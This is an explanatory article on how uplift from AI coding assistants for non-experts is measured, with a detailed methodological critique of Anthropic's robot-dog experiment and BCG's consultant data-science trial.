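# Uplift from AI coding assistants for non-experts in unfamiliar technical domains: how it is measured and what the evidence shows

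## What uplift is and how a study estimates it

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give the same task to people with and without the AI and compare the results. When the task is technical, the AI is often a coding assistant, which writes, explains or corrects code, either in a chat window or by completing lines as the user types. Some assistants are coding agents, which also run commands and edit files over many steps. Researchers have tested these tools with people working outside their training, including consultants doing data science and engineers handling a robot for the first time.

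The method comes from medicine and economics, and much of its recent use concerns dangerous knowledge rather than ordinary work. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run these experiments. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, 15 were randomised trials. Biology was the most common subject, and others included software engineering and cybersecurity. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

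Uplift is the difference, caused by access to the AI, between how people perform on a task with it and how the same people would have performed without it. It can be zero or negative. Nobody can observe this difference directly, so all of these studies have to estimate it.

Paskov and colleagues keep the word "uplift" because the field has settled on it, but they call it a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead prefers "treatment effect", which doesn't imply that the effect is positive or negative. The same paper lists the different ways organisations have used "uplift". RAND, an American research institute, uses it to mean any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it to mean the help a bad actor gets in causing real-world harm. OpenAI has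 applied it to changes from one model version to the next, rather than to changes in human performance.

The paper also criticizes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for using the word "uplift" without defining a method. That criticism no longer fully applies, because Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), an experiment in which its staff programmed a robot dog, describes one. People are randomly divided into a group with AI and a group without, and uplift is the difference in performance between them, "the advantage (if any) provided by AI."

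Researchers also disagree about what uplift is an increase in. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call the notion "not well defined" and separate knowledge from practical skill. A person may be able to describe a procedure and still fail to carry it out in the lab. With coding, the assistant can do the work itself, so someone can hand in a working program without gaining knowledge or skill. Whether that counts as uplift depends on whether the researcher is interested in the program or the person's abilities, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

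### Three kinds of non-expert

A non-expert is a person without training in the domain of the task. That covers people who have little else in common.

One kind of non-expert is a programmer working in a new domain. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited regular Python users and gave them an unfamiliar Python library. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. A second kind is a professional who does not program, such as a consultant who understands a client's business but has never written a data analysis. The third is a beginner who knows neither programming nor the subject.

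A programmer, a consultant and a beginner would respond differently to the same faulty code from an assistant. The programmer can run it, read the error message and guess which line is at fault. The consultant probably can't find the line, but may notice that a forecast of negative sales makes no sense. The beginner may have no way of telling that anything is wrong. They also differ in what they could do without the assistant. The programmer might have finished the task anyway, which leaves little for the AI to add. A beginner who would have got nowhere can show a very large gain or none, depending on whether the assistant's answer works at the first try. So a result for experienced programmers is weak evidence about consultants, and even weaker evidence about beginners.

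Skill with AI tools varies independently of these factors. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning the tools. Two trials of beginners can therefore produce different results if only one recruited people who chat with an AI every day.

### Random assignment, and being offered AI against using it

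Uplift can't be measured simply by comparing people who already use AI with people who don't, because those who take up a tool may be more motivated or more capable to begin with. Comparing the same people with and without AI can also fail. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams where it was not. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from AI.

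Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the assistant, so that talent, motivation and prior experience do not systematically favour either group. The groups still differ by luck, and the difference can be large when there are few participants. Careful studies therefore report a confidence interval, the range of effects that the data do not rule out. Studies can also randomise whole teams or individual tasks instead of people.

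Most of these trials, including Shen and Tamkin's, use a between-subject design, in which each person works either with the AI or without it. In a within-subject design, each person does both, on different tasks. A slow worker is slow in both conditions, so differences between people largely cancel and the study needs fewer participants. But the first task affects the second. For example, someone who has just watched an assistant load a data file will know how to do it in the next task. Researchers can vary the order and swap the tasks around, but non-experts will still be more familiar with the domain by the second task, which is a problem when the study is about unfamiliar domains.

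Even perfect randomisation only assigns access to the AI, and some people in the assisted group will barely use it. Comparing everyone offered the AI with everyone not offered it therefore estimates the effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect. This is the right measure for an employer deciding whether to buy licences, since some staff will ignore the tool too. If the tool helps, the effect of using it is usually larger than the effect of offering it.

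The standard way to estimate the effect among people who used the assistant is to divide the effect of the offer by the difference in AI use between the two groups. Suppose the offer raises the completion rate by 20 percentage points, four in five people in the assisted group use the AI, and nobody in the other group does. The effect on the users is then 20 / 0.8 = 25 points. This assumes that the offer did nothing for the people who ignored it. Dropping those people from the analysis instead would undo the randomisation, because they may be the most confident programmers or the most lost. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the effect of the offer as the main result and the effect among users as a check on it. It also suggests that a study define "use" in advance, for example as working with the assigned tool on more than 80% of the tasks.

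### What researchers measure

The simplest outcome is the completion rate, the share of people who finish the task. It is easy to understand and hard to dispute, but it depends heavily on the task's difficulty. A study will find little or no uplift in completion if the task is so easy that nearly everyone finishes without AI, or so hard that nobody finishes even with it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task in their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was too easy to reveal uplift, though they had also helped people who got stuck. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a protein. Five used the internet and ChatGPT o1, with model access supplied by OpenAI, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the other five, a gap of 40 percentage points. After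 a second attempt, the totals were four and three, a gap of 20 points. A chemical test then did not detect the protein in the samples of one person in each group who had been counted as finishing. The researchers recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without assistance.

This is sensible advice for detecting uplift, but a task chosen because unassisted people fail at it will tend to show a large effect. The size of that effect is weak evidence of how much AI helps with ordinary tasks, many of which people could manage with a search engine and some patience. Anthropic openly described making a similar choice. It wanted a task hard enough to fill a day, but not so hard that both teams would make minimal progress, which would hide any uplift.

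Completion time is a good measure of uplift in programming, since most technical tasks do get finished eventually. But it doesn't measure whether the work is correct, and a person who accepts wrong code without looking at it will finish very quickly. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small randomised study in which five people, all co-authors of the study, tried to reproduce the computations in 20 papers. Those who worked with an AI agent were faster and recovered better from obstacles, but the researchers had no answer key, so they could not tell whether the reproductions were correct.

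Researchers can also split a task into steps and count the share each person gets right, which gives credit for partial progress. The weighting is somewhat arbitrary, since importing a spreadsheet may count as much as choosing the statistical model. The steps also often depend on each other, so a person stuck on step two of ten scores nothing for the last eight, including any they could have done. The Los Alamos team addresses this dependence by building the task in segments that participants can start even if they failed the previous one.

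Counting errors reveals mistakes that task time doesn't measure, provided someone looks for them. An automatic test finds only the kinds of mistake its author thought of. Error counts also favour participants who do very little, since a function they never write can't contain bugs.

All of these measure work done while the AI is available. To find out what people have learned, researchers test them again without it. Shen and Tamkin quizzed their participants on the new library straight after the coding tasks, and those who had used the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 17% lower than those who had not. An immediate quiz can't show what people remember a month later. A low score also doesn't prove that the assistant was useless for a job the person will always do with it open.

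### Four formulas on one small data set

Time is also hard to measure because experiments have time limits. Shen and Tamkin allowed 35 minutes for two tasks. If a participant is still working at the limit, their completion time is known only to be more than 35 minutes. Statisticians call this a censored time. It is informative, but it can't be averaged because its exact value is unknown.

The invented data below show the difference this makes. Ten people have 60 minutes to attempt a ten-step data analysis. Finishing means getting all ten steps right.

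| Assisted (invented) | Steps correct | Minutes | Unassisted (invented) | Steps correct | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 24 | U1 | 10 | 40 |
| A2 | 10 | 30 | U2 | 10 | 48 |
| A3 | 10 | 36 | U3 | 6 | over 60 |
| A4 | 10 | 42 | U4 | 5 | over 60 |
| A5 | 5 | over 60 | U5 | 4 | over 60 |

**Difference in means.** Write Mₐ for the assisted group's average number of correct steps and Mᵤ for the unassisted group's:

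Mₐ − Mᵤ = 9 − 7 = 2 steps

**Difference in completion rates.** Four of five assisted people finished, and two of five unassisted:

pₐ − pᵤ = 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points

**Ratio of times.** Taking only the people who finished, the assisted average is 33 minutes and the unassisted average 44:

Tₐ / Tᵤ = 33 / 44 = 0.75

By this measure, the assistant saves a quarter of the time. But the comparison is between the four best assisted people and the two best unassisted people. If the assistant helps weaker people finish, their slower times raise the assisted group's average time and make the assistant look less useful. Entering 60 minutes for everyone who ran out of time gives a ratio of 38.4 / 53.6, or about 0.72, but this treats U5, who had completed only four steps, as if they were about to finish.

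The median, the time of the middle person, is safer. It is 36 minutes in the assisted group, while the middle person in the unassisted group, U3, took more than 60. The ratio of medians is therefore below 36 / 60 = 0.6, however long the unfinished attempts would have taken. The estimate for the same ten people is 0.75, 0.72 or less than 0.6, depending on how the analyst handles the four who ran out of time.

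**Cohen's d.** This divides the difference in means by the typical spread between people, so that studies with different scales can sit side by side:

d = (Mₐ − Mᵤ) / s, where s = √{[(nₐ − 1)sₐ² + (nᵤ − 1)sᵤ²] / (nₐ + nᵤ − 2)}

Here nₐ and nᵤ are the group sizes, and sₐ² and sᵤ² are the variances within each group (the sum of the squared distances from the group's mean, divided by one less than the group size). The variances are 5 and 8, so the pooled standard deviation s is √[(4 × 5 + 4 × 8) / 8] = √6.5, about 2.55 steps, and d = 2 / 2.55, about 0.78. For comparison, the group without AI in Shen and Tamkin scored higher on the quiz, with a d of 0.738.

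The weakness of d is that it depends on who took part. A two-step improvement gives a large d among people of very similar ability but a small one in a group of mixed ability. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for reporting the effect in its original units alongside d, and warns against labelling values small or large by convention without a reason from the domain.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, the performance of humans with AI divided by that of humans alone. The paper argues that because the ratio has no units, it allows comparison across tasks, but this seems too optimistic. In the invented data, U is 2 for the completion rate and about 1.29 for the steps, even though both come from the same people on the same afternoon. A rise in completion from 1% to 4% gives U = 4, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives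 only U = 2, though the second lets far more people finish. When no unassisted person succeeds, H is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability. In a group of five, though, there may be no successes just because the sample is too small to include someone who could do the task.

Studies that report uplift as a ratio are hard to compare with studies that report a difference in means, because one measure cannot be converted into the other without the underlying group scores. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, includes both kinds of result in a table of earlier experiments. The table lists ratios such as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 alongside a study that tested a difference in means and found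 no significant difference.

### What to compare the result with

Uplift is measured against non-experts working without the AI assistant, who always have some other form of help. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, safety researchers often give this comparison group basic internet access. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that programmers already had editors with automatic completion before GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, so studies of Copilot measured what it added to those editors. The same assistant will show more uplift if the comparison group has a printed manual than if it has a search engine and a good tutorial.

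An expert benchmark is the score of trained specialists on the same task, and it shows how far the non-experts are from expert performance. If experts average 9.5 steps on the invented task, they lead the unassisted group by 2.5 steps, and the assistant closes 2 of those, or 80% of the gap. If the experts led by 20 steps on some longer task, the same gain would close only a tenth of the gap. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts, so the specialists may also differ from the non-experts in other ways, such as being older, better paid or more used to being tested. The benchmark can still show readers that non-experts may double their score and remain poor at the task.

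The AI-alone baseline is the AI's score on the same task with no human help beyond starting it and approving its steps. Vaccaro and colleagues want it in every uplift study, because without it a reader can't tell a person working well with an AI from a person passing along the AI's answer. They divide the assisted score by the better of the two separate scores, human alone or AI alone. If the AI alone gets 8 of the 10 invented steps, this synergy ratio is 9 / 8, or 1.125, which means the person improved on the AI's score. If the AI alone gets all 10, the ratio is 0.9, which means the person lowered it.

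The baseline goes out of date faster than anything else in a study. In *Project Fetch*, Anthropic's follow-up to the robot-dog experiment of August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) describe checking before that experiment whether Claude Opus 4.1, the model of the time, could do the tasks on its own. A later model, Opus 4.7, attempted them without a human team. According to Benzinga, a financial news site, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 completed every step that at least one human team had managed, at least ten times faster, but still struggled to steer the ball back to its starting area.

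An AI's strong performance on its own does not guarantee uplift. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could produce complete, correct code for both tasks when asked, but the assisted group was not significantly faster on average. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the time some participants spent interacting with the assistant. A few asked as many as 15 questions or spent more than 30% of the available time writing them.

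## Eight researchers programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic brought eight of its own researchers and engineers to a warehouse for a day and asked them to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. All eight were volunteers, and none had much experience with robots. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 and four to a team that had only the internet and one another. It published the results that November as Project Fetch. Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff also ran the experiment and wrote it up.

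The participants were programmers who were new to robotics. Anthropic chose this domain partly because, in an earlier test in simulation, Claude working alone could not yet train a machine-learning model to control a four-legged robot. People therefore still had work to do, and the experiment would be worth repeating as the models improved.

### Three phases and eight tasks

In the first phase, each team used a handheld controller from the manufacturer to steer the robot and bring the ball back to a patch of fake grass. This was practice, and Anthropic expected no uplift. The two teams' controllers were not equivalent, so their times can't be used to check whether the teams were equally capable to begin with.

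In the second phase, the teams used their own computers instead of the controllers. They had to connect to the robot's video camera and to its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Then they had to write a program to drive the robot and use that program to bring the ball back. In the third phase, the robot had to find and fetch the ball without a human driver. This required a way of tracking its own position (localisation), a program to detect the ball in the camera image, and code to join everything together.

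The assisted team finished seven of the eight tasks and the unassisted team finished six. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The assisted team came close. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not control it well enough to bring it back. The unassisted team also did not finish the ball detector.

The teams differed much more clearly in speed than in the number of tasks they finished, where the gap was only one in eight. They had all day, so even a slow team could finish most of the list. Both teams finished four of the programming tasks: the two sensor connections, the control program and localisation. According to Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, these took the assisted team 181 minutes in total and the unassisted team 361, about twice as long.

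### Where the three hours went

The unassisted team was faster at two of those four tasks: writing the control program, once it had a video feed, and localisation. It was still 180 minutes slower over the four tasks together, so it must have lost more than 180 minutes on the two sensor connections.

There are several ways to connect to this robot, and a lot of information about them online, some of it wrong. According to Anthropic, the assisted team used Claude to work through the options more efficiently and avoid being misled. The unassisted team believed some incorrect claims, discarded the easiest method early on, and still had no connection by the lunch break. Once it had the camera working, it moved on to the third phase, while one member stayed on the lidar and got it working only near the end of the day.

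Claude helped the team find out which of several documented methods worked on unfamiliar hardware, which a roboticist who had used the machine before would already know. This is a narrower finding than that Claude halves programming time, because the unassisted team was able to write the code that came afterwards. A consultant who does not program probably could not have written it, so the assistant might have helped such a person just as much in the later steps.

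One person worked on the lidar while the other three worked on the third phase. If Anthropic timed the lidar task from start to finish, the total of 361 minutes counts this overlap twice and includes time when only a quarter of the team was on the lidar task. The unassisted team's disadvantage would then be smaller in hours of labour than in recorded minutes.

A bigger worry is that much of the gap comes from one decision. Another four people without Claude might have tried the easiest connection method first and been driving the robot by mid-morning. With only one team in each condition, no significance test can separate the effect of Claude from that kind of luck.

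### Which way the flaws push

The factor of two is hard to take at face value because some events during the day may have inflated it and others may have reduced it.

After watching the unassisted team struggle with the connection for "quite some time", the organisers gave it a hint. This makes the measured uplift too small, because the team took 361 minutes with outside help at exactly the step where it was furthest behind, and would presumably have taken longer without it. The hint matters even more for the completion count. Nearly everything after the first phase depended on a working connection, so if the team had never made one, it might have finished only one of the eight tasks, rather than the six reported against the assisted team's seven.

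The choice of participants, by contrast, probably widened the gap between the teams. Everyone on the unassisted team used Claude every day at work, and all of them remarked on how strange it felt to lose it. Some said the day made them feel that their coding skills had become less sharp, though Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had come out only six months earlier. Unlike programmers who had never had an assistant, they had lost one overnight and had no time to get back into old habits. Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less familiar with AI, who would be less disoriented without the assistant and would need time to learn to use it well. The experiment therefore comes closer to measuring what Anthropic's staff lose when Claude is unavailable than what a hobbyist would gain by starting to use it.

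Both teams worked in the same room, which may have inflated the measured uplift. The assisted team was already driving its robot while the other was still trying to connect. At one point the assisted team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, with the other team's table less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anything, but the episode hurt the unassisted team's morale. Seeing the other team so far ahead may also have made the unassisted team try less hard.

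The assisted team spent time on work that wasn't requested. Its members built alternative controllers, including one that used laptop keys and another that took commands in plain English, such as a command to do push-ups. They also pursued several approaches to localisation in parallel. By about the time the unassisted team had finished, one of these approaches worked except that the coordinates in its plot were flipped. Instead of fixing the flip, the team switched to another member's approach, failed with that, and then returned to the original and repaired it.

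These side projects slowed the assisted team, so the measured uplift may understate what Claude can do for a disciplined team. But they are not a flaw in the same sense as the hint, because people produced more code and tried more things in response to code becoming easier to produce. If access to an assistant leads people to pursue side projects, that is part of the effect of access, and correcting for it would estimate the uplift for hypothetical, more focused users. Anthropic reasonably points out that the exploration might have been useful in a less competitive setting.

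The control programs also differed in quality. The assisted team took longer to write its program, but it gave the operator live video from the robot. The unassisted team's program sent only occasional still images, which made steering awkward. The completion times do not reflect this difference, so the comparison on this task is unfair to Claude. The assisted team might have been faster if the programs had been of equal quality.

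Nobody measured the size of any of these effects, so the figure can't be corrected for them. The direction of the overall result seems believable to me only for the connection step, where the gap was largest even though the hint should have narrowed it.

It is unclear how well the assisted team understood its own software. Participants on both teams guessed that the unassisted team would do better on a quiz about the software library, but nobody gave them one. Shen and Tamkin's later experiment makes the guess plausible, since people who had used an assistant scored lower on such a quiz.

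### Counting words in the transcripts

Anthropic recorded both teams for a video about the experiment and used the transcripts to compare their moods. Claude wrote a program that estimated how often each team asked questions and counted words from lists associated with positive emotion, negative emotion and confusion. Counting words this way is a common technique in psychology.

The unassisted team expressed confusion at twice the rate of the assisted team, asked 44% more questions and used more negative language throughout. The difference in net emotion (positive words minus negative words) was not statistically significant. The assisted team's disappointment at running out of time and the unassisted team's delight at finally getting things to work narrowed this difference.

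The count of questions is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that the unassisted members may have been more engaged with one another, and observers did see them consult more and plan in more depth, while members of the assisted team mostly worked one-on-one with Claude. But people using Claude type many of their questions, and a microphone can't pick those up, so the assisted team may have asked just as many in total. Confusion may be undercounted for the same reason, since someone who is lost can paste an error message into the chat instead of saying something to a colleague.

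The significance tests raise a further problem. For one of the transcript comparisons, a footnote gives a p-value of 0.0017 and a Cohen's d of 2.16. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. It comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which puts all the observations in order and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. Anthropic does not state what the observations were, but they can't have been the eight people. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four. Even if every member of one team had ranked above every member of the other, the exact two-sided p-value would be:

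p = 2 / 70 ≈ 0.029

This is about 17 times larger than the published value. An exact test needs at least 13 observations to reach 0.0017, so Anthropic probably compared stretches of the recording or individual remarks. Such observations are not independent, because a team that can't connect to its robot stays frustrated from one stretch to the next, and one member's bad mood affects what the others say. The small p-value is good evidence that the two conversations differed, but not that Claude caused the difference. The large d has the same weakness, because it divides the gap by the variation between pieces of conversation rather than between people or teams.

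### Claude without the team

When Anthropic tried Opus 4.1 on its own before the 2025 experiment, the model got stuck connecting to the robot, as the unassisted team did. Anthropic published its repeat with Opus 4.7 in June 2026. The newer model worked through Claude Code at maximum reasoning effort and made three attempts at each task.

| | Assisted team (Opus 4.1, 2025) | Unassisted team (2025) | Opus 4.7 alone (2026) |
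|---|---|---|---|
| Four programming tasks that both teams finished | 181 min | 361 min | 9 min 35 s |
| The same four plus ball detection | 264 min | did not finish | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 10,309 | 1,136 | 1,045 |
| Autonomous fetching | not achieved | not achieved | not achieved |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 alone was about 19 times faster than the assisted team and 38 times faster than the unassisted team, partly for the same reason as in 2025. The human teams had struggled to choose between several ways of accessing the sensors, while the model quickly chose the best one, and much of its code worked on the first try. The model also chose an outdated algorithm for detecting objects, which is probably why one of the three detection attempts took much longer than the others, but it still got the detector to work.

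The line counts give some reason to doubt that code volume indicates productivity. In 2025 the assisted team wrote 10,309 lines of code, nine times as many as the unassisted team. Opus 4.7 later finished the same programming tasks with about a tenth as many lines as the assisted team, and slightly fewer than the unassisted team. Most of the assisted team's code was evidently not necessary for the tasks.

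Anthropic also did preliminary trials with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.7, but left them out because the experimental set-up and the way the company ran the model would have made the comparison unfair.

### When the AI is faster than the people it assists

In 2025, the team using Claude connected to the robot without a hint. Opus 4.1 could not connect by itself, and the unassisted team had not managed it before the organisers gave a hint. The people and Claude must each have supplied something the other lacked. In that situation, uplift can naturally be read as the help a tool gives to a person doing the work.

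The assisted team took 181 minutes and the AI in the 2026 result took 10, but the team had an older model. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of removing the people with the effect of ten months of progress in AI, and it doesn't show that people now slow the work down. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to give Opus 4.7 to a new team of non-experts, which it did not do.

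It isn't hard to guess the range of outcomes, though. Suppose the members of such a team simply handed the four tasks to the model and approved its commands. They would finish in about 10 minutes, and against the unassisted team of 2025 the uplift would be:

361 − 10 = 351 minutes, or a factor of about 36

By the definition used here, this would be far more uplift than the 180 minutes of the original experiment, even though the people did far less. If they instead questioned the model's choices, split the work and built extra controllers, they would take longer. The uplift would then fall as they contributed more, unless their contribution improved the result.

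If nearly all of the performance comes from the model, the figure would be much the same for a roboticist, a consultant or a beginner, as long as each could plug in a cable and approve a command. That is useful to anyone who wants to know whether an untrained person can now get such a robot running. But running the model alone three times would answer that question with less effort than taking eight engineers away from their jobs for a day.

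Anthropic describes a general sequence in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally the models do most of the work themselves. It says it has seen the same sequence in cybersecurity. In Project Fetch, connecting to sensors and writing control software went through this sequence in less than a year, but fetching has not so far.

### What the repeat left out

Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 six of the original eight tasks. It dropped the first phase because a language model can't hold a physical controller. It also dropped the timed task in which a person used the new program to bring the ball back. A researcher confirmed that Claude's program worked but did not time a retrieval.

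That second omission is unfortunate, because it removed the one task where a non-expert and the newer model would have worked together. After some practice, the people in the 2025 experiment could steer the robot by hand to nudge the ball back to the grass. This requires seeing at once that the ball has gone off course, relating the error to the last command and adjusting the next one. Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball, as the human-written programs had done, but could not control it well enough to bring the ball back. Anthropic accepts that a person steering the robot may still do better than the model at some tasks. The best arrangement in mid-2026 may well have been for Claude to write the controller in a few minutes and a person to drive the robot with it, but nobody has published a time for that combination.

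One Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers did write a program that fetched the ball autonomously. This is the project's closest thing to an expert benchmark. Although it is based on one person and has no published time, it shows that the task was possible and that neither the non-experts nor the model had reached expert level on it. Anthropic thinks current models would very likely succeed with more time and additional supporting software.

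Other tests on the same type of robot suggest why the last step is so much harder than the rest. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), also published by Anthropic, tested language models with several ways of controlling robots, from setting the force at each joint to sending simple commands such as "forward" or "turn" to a ready-made walking program. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, which in real time would take about 83 commands per second. Without extended reasoning, they managed fewer than one every two seconds. They did much better with the ready-made program. Project Fetch's tasks were at the easier end of this range because none required anyone to work out how the robot should move its legs.

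Even with the walking program, the models had trouble tracking their position. Berman and colleagues asked several of them to take the real robot once around an office corridor using only its camera, and every one failed. Some walked past the turn. Others acted as if they had already turned and went the wrong way. In simulation, a compass reading improved the navigation score of every model the researchers tested, more reliably than extra visual aids did. The physical runs were too few and informal to give a failure rate. But steering a ball home also requires keeping track of one's position while moving, which a person holding a controller does without much thought.

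The repeat still relied on some human work that it did not count. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. Researchers also judged whether each attempt had succeeded. None of this is programming or takes robotics training, but human oversight matters when the robot can walk into people. In the corridor tests, Claude Opus 4.6 assessed a small bin as safely out of the way and then steered the robot into it. The robot caught a leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone intervened.

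Choosing a comparison is also harder if an unassisted team is no longer a realistic alternative. *Project Pilot*, a later study by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, examined whether AI can fly a drone through an office to find and follow a person. It had no unassisted group. The two companies argued that people working without AI are less and less representative of how anyone writes software. Andon Labs staff, who knew AI well but were not full-time roboticists, worked with coding agents to produce a solution for each of five sub-tasks, and the models then had to match those solutions on their own.

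The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the human-AI team on four of the five sub-tasks in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average run did so on only three. On the real drone, it failed to get from room to room because it had built a faulty map, and it flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The comparison shows that people were still needed to turn video of the office into an accurate map, but it can't measure uplift because nobody did the tasks without AI.

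## Consultants doing data science work

In March and April 2024, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran a much larger trial, with an unassisted group and an expert benchmark. It asked its consultants to do data science tasks outside their usual work and gave half of them ChatGPT running GPT-4. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* that the consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it on all three tasks and came close to the level of BCG's data scientists on two. The evidence for the improvement is strong, but the comparison with data scientists is weaker than it looks.

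BCG sells advice on AI, and ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, helped write the tasks. Wiles, of Boston University, was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment, and all her co-authors have worked for BCG or OpenAI. Wiles lists the paper on her university page as in press at *Nature Human Behaviour*.

### Two groups and three tasks

The researchers assigned 986 consultants, 493 to each group. They used stratified assignment, first sorting people by gender, location, job level, coding skill, degree and experience of coding with ChatGPT, and then randomising among similar people. Plain randomisation could by chance have put most of the competent programmers in one group. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

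Both groups had 15 to 20 minutes of training. The assisted group practised prompting ChatGPT on technical problems, and the unassisted group practised using Google, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the teaching site Khan Academy. The trial therefore compares ChatGPT plus a short lesson with web search plus a short lesson. According to BCG, the assisted group also had ChatGPT's Advanced Data Analysis feature, which can run Python code on files the user uploads.

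Each person did two of the three tasks, chosen at random, with up to 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding.** Participants wrote Python to clean and merge two messy data files and find the five customers with the highest average cost in a given period. The instructions explained which cleaning steps to take, so the task tested whether people could produce working code rather than whether they knew what the data needed.
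- **Statistics.** Participants corrected a flawed analysis plan of the kind ChatGPT might produce, interpreted plots and calculated probabilities. The researchers told them not to paste the questions into ChatGPT or Google.
- **Prediction.** Participants used past international football results to estimate how predictable each match was, as the basis for an investment strategy.

The task designers made sure that GPT-4 could help participants but would get the answer wrong if a participant simply gave it the question. For the expert benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists volunteered to do the same work without AI.

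Consultants had some reason to try hard. According to the trial's registration, *Upskilling in Data Science with GenAI* (Abbadi, 2024), taking part would count towards their career development, and top performers would get recognition from BCG's leadership, a small group chat with OpenAI and OpenAI merchandise.

### Scores against the data scientists

Wiles and colleagues set the data scientists' average at 0. For coding and statistics, a score of −1 means no points, so an average of −0.14 means the group earned 86% of the data scientists' average. The table gives the scores in hundredths, which the paper calls percentage points.

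| Task | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −14 | −63 | 49 |
| Statistics | −12 | −32 | 20 |
| Prediction | −26 | −43 | 17 |

ChatGPT also saved time on two tasks. Among people who submitted work, the assisted group was about 9 minutes faster on coding, where the unassisted group averaged 78 minutes, and 14 minutes faster on prediction. ChatGPT made no clear difference to the time spent on statistics.

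ChatGPT's benefit on the statistics task varied widely by type of question. It raised scores by 39 points on finding errors in an AI's analysis plan, 19 on reading plots and 7 on probability. However, the researchers had planted the errors and told people to look for them.

The prediction scores are harder to interpret. There was no single right answer, so the researchers measured the distance from each consultant's list of match scores to the nearest data scientist's list. A consultant could score well by being close to any data scientist, whether or not that data scientist had a good model. The data scientists also get a perfect score automatically, because each list is at zero distance from itself. A fairer benchmark would compare each data scientist with the others, and they would then presumably score below 0 too. The 26-point gap therefore probably exaggerates how far the assisted consultants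 were from expert work.

BCG found that consultants with ChatGPT were 15 percentage points more likely to choose and properly apply machine-learning methods on this task. BCG also reports that they were more likely to be "led astray", because ChatGPT tended to get the goal wrong when someone pasted in the whole question. Their average was still better than the unassisted group's, so the good advice must have outweighed the bad. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which covers BCG's previous experiment with 758 participants, reports that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult.

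### How close to expert is 86%?

Wiles and colleagues write that the assisted group did "just as well as the data scientists" on coding because the 95% confidence interval for the gap includes zero. Based on the published standard error, the interval runs from 30 points below the data scientists to 2 points above, which is consistent with equal performance but also with a large shortfall.

The statistics result shows the problem with this reasoning. In statistics, the assisted group scored 12 points below the benchmark, a slightly smaller gap than in coding, but the paper concludes that it did not match the data scientists. The verdicts differ only because the statistics estimate is more precise, with an interval from 21 to 4 points below. Failing to detect a gap does not show that there is none, especially with such a small benchmark group. The number of observations in the regressions implies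 that only about 31 of the 44 data scientists have a coding score. Supporting a claim of equality would have required deciding beforehand how small a gap counts as negligible, then showing that the whole interval lies within that limit.

A second problem is what the coding score measures, which is the share of ten steps that a person got right, with harder steps counting for more. Abbadi originally registered a score of 1 for naming the right five customers and 0 for anything else. The researchers switched because only five people in the assisted group and nobody in the unassisted group got everything right. They explain the change openly, and it is reasonable for such a hard task.

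The choice of outcome changes the result a great deal, though. Among people who submitted coding work, 5 of 167 succeeded with ChatGPT and 0 of 133 succeeded without it, a difference of 3 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The trial therefore found a small and statistically uncertain effect on the registered outcome, and a 49-point effect on partial progress.

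Partial progress is useful to a consultant who can pass the file to a colleague, but much less so to a client who asked for the names of five customers, because 97% of the assisted group did not produce the correct list. A high step score also doesn't mean that a person nearly had the answer, since a single mistake in cleaning the data can put the wrong customers at the top even if the person then merged the files correctly.

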